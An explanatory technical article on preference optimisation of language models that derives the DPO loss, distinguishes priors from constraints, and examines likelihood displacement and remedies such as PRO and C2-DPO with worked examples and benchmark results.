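# Can the constraints used in preference optimisation of language models be derived from explicit priors?

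## What do "prior" and "constraint" mean in preference optimisation?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which answers are better. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Neither stage teaches the model much about which of two fluent answers people would prefer, and preference optimisation is meant to do so.

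The judgements usually compare two answers that a model has produced for the same prompt. A human labeller, or another model in the labeller's place, picks the better one. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the "loser"). Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

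Preference pairs alone don't determine the trained model, so every training method adds something to them. Researchers call this addition a prior in some papers and a constraint in others, sometimes when referring to the same mathematical term. A prior describes what is probable before seeing the evidence, while a constraint rules out or penalises certain solutions. Distinguishing them requires some mathematics, starting with the model that assigns a probability to a choice between two answers.

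### From pairs to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model goes back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952, and statisticians have applied it to taste tests and chess games as well as to text. It gives each answer a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly. The chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

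The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such data, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. They minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 fit a pair as well as 102 and 101. The data therefore determine the rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts.

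### The reward-minus-KL objective

The second stage of RLHF trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy should earn high reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training. For each prompt the objective is

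$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a policy gives zero probability to answers that hold half of the reference model's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. Its divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.07 units of reward, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

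Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, which pure reward maximisation would reduce to a few high-scoring answers. The developer chooses the weight $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

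### The DPO loss, step by step

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces both stages of RLHF with a single loss on the preference pairs. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the paper appeared in May 2023 and that practitioners took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Much of the later work on priors and constraints starts from the DPO loss, so its derivation is worth following in full.

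The first step is to find the policy that maximises the reward-minus-KL objective. The prompt stays the same throughout, so from here on $\pi(y)$ and $r(y)$ are short for $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $r(x,y)$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]
= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

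This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

makes it a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

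For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These add up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing by $Z$ gives a policy of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With the same rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the third answer gets more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

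The second step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the third answer's log-ratio is $\log(0.53/0.2) = 0.97$ and $\log Z = 1.03$, which add up to its reward of 2. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which one can compute from a policy and its reference model. The second term is hard to compute in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

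The third step removes the obstacle. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice, one arrives at the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

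At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the preferred answer increases relative to that of the rejected answer.

The derivation excludes no reward function. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward. However, the closed-form step assumes that the policy can be chosen freely from all possible policies. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this is never true in real training, because the network's architecture, early stopping and weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) all restrict the policy. These restrictions are also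 constraints, although they do not appear in the loss.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior

The DPO loss is a negative log-likelihood, so minimising it means looking for the policy that makes the observed choices most probable. A Bayesian treatment combines this likelihood with a prior.

Suppose a labeller compares answers A and B three times and picks A each time. Let $q$ be the unknown chance that A wins a comparison. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given $q$, here $q^3$. It is highest at $q = 1$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is that A always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies an infinite reward gap between A and B, but three comparisons are weak evidence for such a large gap.

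A prior is a probability distribution over $q$ held before the comparisons. Take one that favours middling values, $p(q) = 6q(1-q)$. Bayes' rule says that the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is proportional to likelihood times prior:

$$p(q\mid\text{data}) \propto p(\text{data}\mid q)\,p(q) = q^3\cdot 6q(1-q).$$

| $q$ | Likelihood | Prior density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
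| 0.7 | 0.343 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The product peaks at $q = 0.8$, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability or density. It corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 4$, about 1.39. The posterior is the whole curve, and its mean, 0.71, differs from its peak.

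This prior has the same effect as two imaginary earlier comparisons, of which A won one, so the estimate is $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8$. A stronger prior, equivalent to ten imaginary wins and ten imaginary losses, would lower the estimate to 0.57. The prior has less effect as real data accumulate. If A won thirty comparisons out of thirty, the weaker prior would give 31/32, or 0.97.

Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

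$$-\log p(q\mid\text{data}) = -\log p(\text{data}\mid q) - \log p(q) + \text{constant}.$$

A prior and a penalty both enter a training loss as an added term, so the formula alone doesn't show whether a given term is a prior or a penalty.

The choice of scale matters as well. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, examined possible priors for rating sports teams. One candidate is flat over the reward gap, from minus to plus infinity. The posterior then peaks at the maximum-likelihood answer, which is why people sometimes describe maximum likelihood as Bayesian inference with a flat prior. But this prior is not a probability distribution, because a constant over an infinite range has an infinite total. In the example of three wins and no losses, the posterior has an infinite total too.

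A prior that is flat over $q$, by contrast, is proper. After three wins, its MAP estimate over $q$ is $q = 1$. Over the reward gap, the same prior is symmetric and peaks at zero, and the posterior peaks at a gap of $\log 4$, which gives $q = 0.8$. The posterior distribution is the same in both cases, but the location of its peak depends on the scale, so anyone who reports a MAP estimate has chosen a scale, even if unintentionally.

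A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior on the reward gap is common. Its negative logarithm is a quadratic penalty, the squared gap divided by twice the variance. With a standard deviation of 1, three wins out of three give a MAP gap of 0.88 and a winning chance of 71 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2, the same three wins give a gap of 1.76 and a chance of 85 per cent.

### Three different things called a prior

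Papers on preference optimisation use the word for distributions over three different unknowns.

| Kind | What is uncertain | Evidence that updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Response prior | Which answer to give | The reward of each answer |
| Reward prior | Which reward function describes the labellers | The preference data |
| Class prior | Whether an answer is good | The text of the answer |

A response prior is a distribution over answers, typically the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed-form optimum as a posterior, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) briefly proves the same equivalence. In the toy case above, the three answers have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. All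 of this assumes that the reward function is known.

A reward prior is a distribution over possible reward functions, held before the preference data are seen. The Gaussian on the reward gap is the simplest case. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "prior" in roughly this sense. It proposes replacing the maximum likelihood estimate with a MAP estimate that adds information from a pre-trained reward model about the two answers.

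A class prior is the probability that an answer to a given prompt is good, before seeing the answer. Each answer carries a label $c$, with $c=1$ for good and $c=0$ for bad. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, write the prior as $p(c=1\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. In their account of DPO it is one half for every prompt, while in their own method a network learns it. The prior can greatly change the probability that a particular answer is good. Suppose good answers take a certain form with probability 0.03 and bad answers with probability 0.01. An answer of that form is then good with probability 0.75 if half of all answers are good, but only 0.25 if a tenth are.

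A claim about one of these distributions does not carry over to the others. For example, showing that the reference model acts as a prior over answers does not establish which reward functions were plausible before labelling began.

### How a constraint differs

A constraint acts on the solution directly. A hard constraint rules some policies out altogether. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, give an example in which the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer must keep the same sum as under the reference model. If the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, their product must stay at 0.0002, so a rise of the first to 0.04 forces the second down to 0.005. A soft constraint leaves every policy available at a price. In the version that Asadi and colleagues implement, the price is a weight $\lambda$ times the square of

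$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

Doubling one probability and halving the other costs nothing. Cutting both to a tenth costs about $21\lambda$.

A response prior assigns probabilities to answers, and the rewards can then shift those probabilities towards any answer whose initial probability was above zero. The rule of Asadi and colleagues instead applies to the finished policy and holds whatever the rewards are.

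A reward prior and a penalty added to every training example behave differently as data accumulate. The prior counts once for each unknown quantity, however many comparisons bear on it, so its share of the total shrinks. The total penalty grows with the dataset. If we added a penalty of $-\log q(1-q)$ for each comparison in the earlier example, three wins out of three would give an estimate of two thirds, and so would three thousand out of three thousand. Such a penalty can still be a prior if every example has its own unknown quantity, but the model then has to include those quantities explicitly.

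A class prior is a distribution over two labels, so it sums to 1 by definition. Fixing it at one half for every prompt also constrains the model, because it excludes all models in which good answers are rarer for hard prompts than for easy ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is both a prior and a constraint. Their general recipe fits the data subject to a condition labelled "PriorInfo", and they speak of "prior constraints".

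Others mix the words more casually, so the label a paper gives a term is weak evidence of where the term came from. Korbak and colleagues derive the KL term from a prior, but in the same paper they say that it "constrains" the policy. Zhao describes the reference model as both a "behavioral prior" and a trust region, a zone that the policy should not leave. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies different choices of divergence under "constraint mechanism", one of the four dimensions along which it sorts methods.

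### Four working criteria

The field has no agreed test for when a constraint counts as derived from a prior. The four working criteria below are based on the conditions for applying Bayes' rule.

1. The data-generating model is written down. It should say how the labels arise given the unknown quantity, as in "each comparison is an independent draw in which A wins with probability $q$". Without it there is no likelihood for a prior to combine with.

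2. The prior is a normalisable distribution, and it does not use the labels it will be combined with. Whelan lists normalisability among the properties a prior on Bradley-Terry strengths should have, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017) adopts the same requirement. The second half guards against counting evidence twice. Someone who updates the prior $6q(1-q)$ on the three wins, and then treats the result as a fresh prior for the same three wins, gets 0.875 instead of 0.8 without having learned anything new.

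3. The loss follows by Bayes' rule. The negative log-posterior should produce the loss that the developers actually minimise, including any term that depends on the unknown quantity. If a step needs an extra factor or a convenient substitution, that step is a separate assumption.

4. The strength of the prior has a meaning that someone can check or estimate. A standard deviation of 1 on the reward gap implies that about 95 per cent of gaps lie between −2 and 2, and so that few answers beat their rivals more than 88 per cent of the time. One can hold that up against repeated judgements of the same pairs. A weight that developers choose only because it gives the best benchmark score offers no such comparison.

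A method may meet only some of these criteria. The criteria concern only where a term comes from, so a loss that fails all four can still train a good model.

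## Why do preference pairs not determine the trained model?

A prior or a constraint matters only where the data leave several solutions equally good. In DPO, every preference pair leaves such a choice, because the loss on a pair depends on the policy only through the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. Many combinations of the two answers' probabilities give the same difference. For example, if training multiplies both probabilities by ten, or divides both by a thousand, the loss on that pair stays the same.

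### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon = 1/11$. Writing $g$ for the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss on the pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

It is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 1-\varepsilon = 10/11$, which means $g = \log 10$. Writing out the implicit rewards turns this into a condition on the two probabilities:

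$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the right-hand side is $10 \times 2 = 20$. The loss requires only that the preferred answer be 20 times as likely as the rejected one.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Ratio | All other answers | Loss |
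|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Solution A | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Solution B | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 20 | 0.9958 | 0.30 |

Both solutions reach a loss of 0.30, the lowest possible with this much label noise. In solution A both probabilities rise, and even the rejected answer becomes twice as likely. In solution B both fall, and the preferred answer drops to a fifth of its original probability. The two probabilities can rise only to about 0.95 and 0.05, because they cannot add up to more than 1, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

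Solution B has 0.001 instead of 0.004 in both the paper's first version and the revised version of June 2025, *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025). This is a slip, because 0.001 is only five times 0.0002 and would correspond to a 71 per cent preference instead of 91 per cent. The error doesn't affect the argument.

With noise-free labels, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, developers stop training at some finite gap, which again fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities. The sum constraint from the previous section would select one of these solutions, with probabilities of about 0.063 and 0.0032.

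This is consistent with the result of Rafailov and colleagues that each family of equivalent rewards corresponds to exactly one policy, because that result concerns a reward function defined on every possible answer. If comparisons linked all the answers to a prompt, directly or through a chain, the data would fix every ratio, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would then fix the probabilities themselves. A real dataset contains only two or a handful of the astronomical number of possible answers to a prompt, and its comparisons link those few only to each other.

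A trained model's position on the line of solutions may depend on the starting point, the learning rate, when training stops and how the network shares parameters between answers. None of these appears in the loss. Kong argues in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that such limits on training can undo DPO's equivalence with RLHF.

### A KL penalty on the dataset alone

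One might expect the KL penalty to settle the matter, since DPO starts from an objective that contains one. But Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, the journal version of the paper, show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective with a much weaker penalty. Let $S$ be the set of answers to a prompt that occur in the dataset. The alternative problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

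The only change is that the sum runs over $S$ instead of all answers. A policy can therefore move arbitrarily far from the reference model on answers outside the dataset.

To find the optimum, consider the gain from adding a little probability to one answer. For an unseen answer the gain is simply its reward, so all the probability outside the dataset goes to the unseen answers with the highest reward, $\hat r$. For an answer in the dataset the gain is $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \beta$. At the optimum the two gains must be equal, because otherwise shifting probability from one answer to the other would help. Solving for the policy gives

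$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\hat r}{\beta} - 1\right)\qquad\text{for } y\in S.$$

When we subtract the log-ratio of one answer in the dataset from that of another, the terms $\hat r/\beta$ and $-1$ cancel, just as $\log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. The difference times $\beta$ is again the reward difference, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The same holds in the remaining case, where the rewards of the dataset's answers are so high that these answers receive all the probability.

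A second lemma applies when at least one unseen answer has a reward at least as high as that of every answer in the dataset. Then $r(y)-\hat r$ is never positive, the exponent is at most $-1$, and at this optimum every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, has at most $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of its reference probability. The condition is plausible when a prompt has two answers in the dataset and many unseen ones, although preference pairs alone cannot confirm it.

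In the running example, let the preferred answer and all the unseen answers have a reward of 0, and the rejected answer a reward of $-\log 10$. The two objectives then give different policies:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all answers | 0.0202 | 0.0010 | 20 |
| Penalty on the dataset only | 0.0074 | 0.0004 | 20 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss. Solution A (0.4 and 0.02) is also an optimum of the weaker objective only if the preferred answer's reward exceeds that of the best unseen answer by about 4. The preferred answer would then win 98 per cent of comparisons with that unseen answer.

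The lemmas show how little of the KL penalty remains in the DPO loss. For each pair, the reference model contributes one number, the ratio of 0.02 to 0.01, so a reference model with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 would give exactly the same loss. The lemmas don't prove that DPO training solves the weaker problem, because the same loss follows from either objective. Asadi and colleagues also acknowledge that they study exact optima, whereas gradient descent generally finds only a local optimum.

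### Why the full penalty does not reward the fall

The factor $1/e$ comes from minimising a single term of the KL divergence. An answer contributes $\pi(y)\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which is negative whenever the policy gives the answer less probability than the reference model does. The contribution is lowest at $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/e$, where it equals $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/e$. If the penalty covers only the dataset, it therefore rewards lowering the probability of recorded answers towards this minimum, whatever their quality.

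Cutting both answers in the example to $1/e$ of their reference probabilities contributes $-0.03/e$, or $-0.0110$, to the penalty. If the penalty is restricted to the dataset, this is the only contribution, so the policy is rewarded by 0.0110 for the cut when $\beta = 1$. The full penalty also counts the answers that receive the lost probability. Their total probability rises from 0.970 to 0.989, which contributes at least $0.989\log(0.989/0.970) = 0.0191$. The full penalty for the cut is therefore at least 0.0081, which is positive, as Gibbs' inequality requires.

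When all answers have the same reward, the optimum of the full objective is the reference model. Under the restricted penalty, the probabilities of both recorded answers still fall to 37 per cent of their reference values, although no one has expressed a preference against either answer.

### Measurements of likelihood displacement

The fall of both probabilities during training is called likelihood displacement. Asadi and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that document it, including the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model.

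Lan and colleagues give a particularly clear example. The prompt asks how many minutes a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both recorded answers divide 200 by 17, round 11.76 to 12 and are correct, and a reward model scores them at 0.95 and 0.91. The log-probabilities of the two answers before and after DPO training were:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
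| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |

These are natural logarithms of the probability of the whole answer. The preferred answer became less likely by a factor of more than $10^{46}$, so a model that had a realistic chance of writing something close to it would now practically never produce that exact text. The rejected answer became less likely by a factor of more than $10^{173}$. Measured by the loss, this is an excellent fit. If the starting model is the reference and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit rewards are $-10.7$ and $-40.0$, their difference is 29.3, and the loss on the pair is about $2\times 10^{-13}$.

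The table covers one pair, so it shows how large the effect can be but not how common it is. Lan and colleagues argue that the effect is worst for pairs like this one, where the two answers are almost equally good, because the loss pushes them apart as hard as it would a good and a bad answer. With their method, which scales down the push against the rejected answer, the preferred answer ended at $-10.4$.

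The gradient of the DPO loss helps explain why training does not restore the probabilities of the two recorded answers after they fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that each update is weighted by $\sigma(-g)$. This weight starts at one half and approaches zero as the gap $g$ grows, whatever the two probabilities are. Before preference training, both answers are far more likely than meaningless strings, so their probabilities can fall a long way. Once the gap is wide, the loss does not push them back up.

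It is less clear why the probabilities fall. Guo and colleagues list three explanations from earlier work, all based on training dynamics: the paired answers have similar internal representations, the updates change the two probabilities at unequal rates, and lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer has side effects on the rest of the distribution (the "squeezing effect"). These explanations are compatible with the argument from the loss, since the dynamics push the policy along the line of solutions and the loss does not prevent this.

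### Likelihood underdetermination and its remedy

Guo and colleagues call the defect "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a specific part of the loss. Take two answers, let $p$ be the chance that the first beats the second, and let $z$ be the difference of their implicit rewards. Since $\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z) = z$, the expected loss on the pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z) = -\left(p-\tfrac12\right)z \;+\; \left[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-z)\right].$$

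Only the first part depends on the preference, and it decreases as the gap widens in the preferred direction. Up to a constant of $\log 2$, the bracket is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$, so it is smallest when the policy has no preference beyond the reference model's. In the running example, with $p = 10/11$ and $z = \log 10$, the first part is $-0.94$ and the bracket is 1.25, and they sum to the loss of 0.30.

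The first part, averaged over pairs drawn from a distribution $\mu$ over answers, is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, apart from a constant. The score $s(y)$ is the answer's average chance of beating another answer, minus one half, so an answer that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons has a score of 0.4. Guo and colleagues call this term the optimizer and the averaged bracket the regularizer.

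The regularizer needs no labels, so developers can compute it on answers outside the labelled pairs. When computed over all possible answers, it is zero only if the policy equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends on the gap within each pair and has the same value for solutions A and B. Guo and colleagues therefore restore the full version and give it an adjustable weight $\alpha$.

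They prove that for any optimum $\pi^*$ of the restored loss, there is a constant $C$ such that the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ equals $C$ for every unseen or tied answer, exceeds $C$ for every answer with a positive score and is below $C$ for every answer with a negative score. This also means that when a prompt has a single labelled pair, the two answers cannot both become less probable than under the reference model. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the ratios average 1 under the reference model, and the highest ratio, that of the preferred answer, must be above 1. With many labelled answers, the same argument guarantees an increase only for the answer with the highest ratio.

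In practice, nobody can sum over all possible answers, and an optimum may not exist if the optimizer outweighs the regularizer. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) avoids this sum by treating all the unseen answers as a single "hyper response" $H$, whose probability is 1 minus that of the labelled answers. In the example, $H$ has a probability of 0.97 under the reference model, 0.58 under solution A and 0.9958 under solution B, so the regularizer now distinguishes between the two solutions. An optimum exists whenever $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold. In the version for preference pairs, $\alpha \ge 1/\eta^2$ is sufficient, where $\eta$ is the share of $\mu$ that the developer assigns to labelled answers.

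When $\alpha$ equals $1/\eta^2$, PRO is DPO with additional, invented comparisons, in which each labelled answer is compared with $H$ and wins half the time. Setting $\eta = 2/3$ in the example gives the real comparison and the two invented ones equal weight. The loss then has a single minimum, where the preferred answer has a probability of 0.036, up from 0.02, and the rejected answer has a probability of 0.0055, down from 0.01. However, the model fits the labels less closely. The preferred answer is 6.5 times as likely as the rejected one instead of 20 times, which corresponds to a 77 per cent preference where the labels indicate 91 per cent.

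The invented comparisons resemble the imaginary wins and losses that represented a prior in the previous section, but they act like a penalty attached to every example. Because $\eta$ fixes in advance what share of the comparisons are invented, eleven comparisons split ten to one and eleven thousand split in the same proportion would both give 0.036.

It also takes a simpler form for answers of realistic length. An answer with a log-probability of $-14.3$ is so unlikely that $H$ has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training, and so an implicit reward of almost exactly zero. Comparing an answer with $H$ then amounts to penalising the size of the answer's implicit reward. Within $H$, the loss cannot distinguish good unseen answers from bad ones. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation on the grounds that the total for $H$ is fixed and nearly all its members start out extremely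 unlikely.

### What PRO achieved

Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred answers during training. To measure the effect on the text itself, they trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with $\beta = 0.1$ for every method. They tracked answer length, a common sign that a model is exploiting its training signal, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Under DPO, answers grew sharply longer during training and their win rate fell substantially. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values.

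Length is an imperfect indicator of the defect, though, because answers can evidently grow longer for other reasons. The KTO method learns from single answers marked as good or bad, not from contrasts within pairs, so it should not have the defect. Yet its answers also grew, from an average length of 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate dropped by 6.64 per cent.

A second experiment trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with rated answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score is how often a judge model picks the trained model's answers over a fixed baseline's, here corrected for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. The last column is each method's average rank across all the study's benchmarks. PRO-P is trained on pairs of answers, and PRO-B is trained on single answers marked good or bad.

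| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.69 | 4.87 | 6.0 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 3.3 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 3.9 |
| PRO-P | 20.21 | 6.06 | 2.0 |
| PRO-B | 20.46 | 6.06 | 1.7 |

Each figure is the method's best over a range of values of $\beta$. PRO consistently outperformed DPO on these two benchmarks, though only modestly on the first, and DPO scored slightly higher on ARC, a test of science questions. The results support the remedy but do not isolate the cause of the improvement, since PRO also has an extra setting to tune.

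The choice of $\alpha$ can greatly affect the trained model. When the researchers discarded 99 per cent of the good answers in the Anthropic data, PRO-B with $\alpha = 2.5$ won only 5.57 per cent of comparisons and produced many repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix this. Raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.21 per cent, above the 53.37 per cent that the method reached with the full dataset, while $\alpha = 25$ gave 52.02 per cent. The theory guarantees that some sufficiently large $\alpha$ yields a well-defined optimum, but the researchers tried several values to find one that produced a good model.

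### When a fall is the right outcome

Asadi and colleagues designed their constraints to prevent the collapse, but in the first version of their paper they observe that raising the preferred answer's probability does not always lead to the best final model. They add that the best performance usually comes from making some unseen answers more likely.

The full reward-minus-KL objective leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier toy case, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the second answer beats the first in 73 per cent of comparisons, so a dataset comparing only those two would usually label it as preferred. But its optimal probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, because the third answer is better still. A preferred answer is only better than one particular alternative, so it should lose probability if both are mediocre and the model can write a good one.

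A fall in a preferred answer's probability therefore does not prove that training failed. In the toy case, the lost probability goes to a better answer because the objective includes that answer's reward. The DPO loss has no term for unseen answers, so the lost probability could equally go to an excellent answer or to nonsense. Asadi and colleagues say they have no clear picture of which unseen answers gain probability in practice, and they leave this question for future work.

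## Which constraints are set by hand, and what makes them heuristic?

The DPO loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, so several research groups have added rules that also fix their level. Such a rule is a hand-set constraint if its designers chose it for its effect on training rather than deriving it from a stated probabilistic model. This section starts with the constraints in *C2-DPO* because Asadi and colleagues define them exactly and prove what they do.

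### The C2-DPO family

The family starts from a function $\varphi$ that is strictly monotonic, meaning that it always increases or always decreases. Its sum over the two answers must keep the value it had under the reference model:

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_w)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_l)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big).$$

Asadi and colleagues prove that if a policy meets this condition and minimises the loss with label noise $\varepsilon$ below one half, it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the reference policy does, and the rejected answer a lower one.

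The proof is by contradiction. With $\varepsilon$ below one half, the factor $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 1, so the ratio condition from the previous section implies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} > \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

If the rejected answer's probability did not fall, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the left-hand side is above 1 and the preferred answer's probability has risen. When $\varphi$ is increasing, the preferred answer's term in the constraint has then grown and the rejected answer's term has not shrunk, so the sum is too large. The rejected answer's probability must therefore fall, and the preferred answer's must rise to compensate. When $\varphi$ is decreasing, the inequalities reverse and the result is the same.

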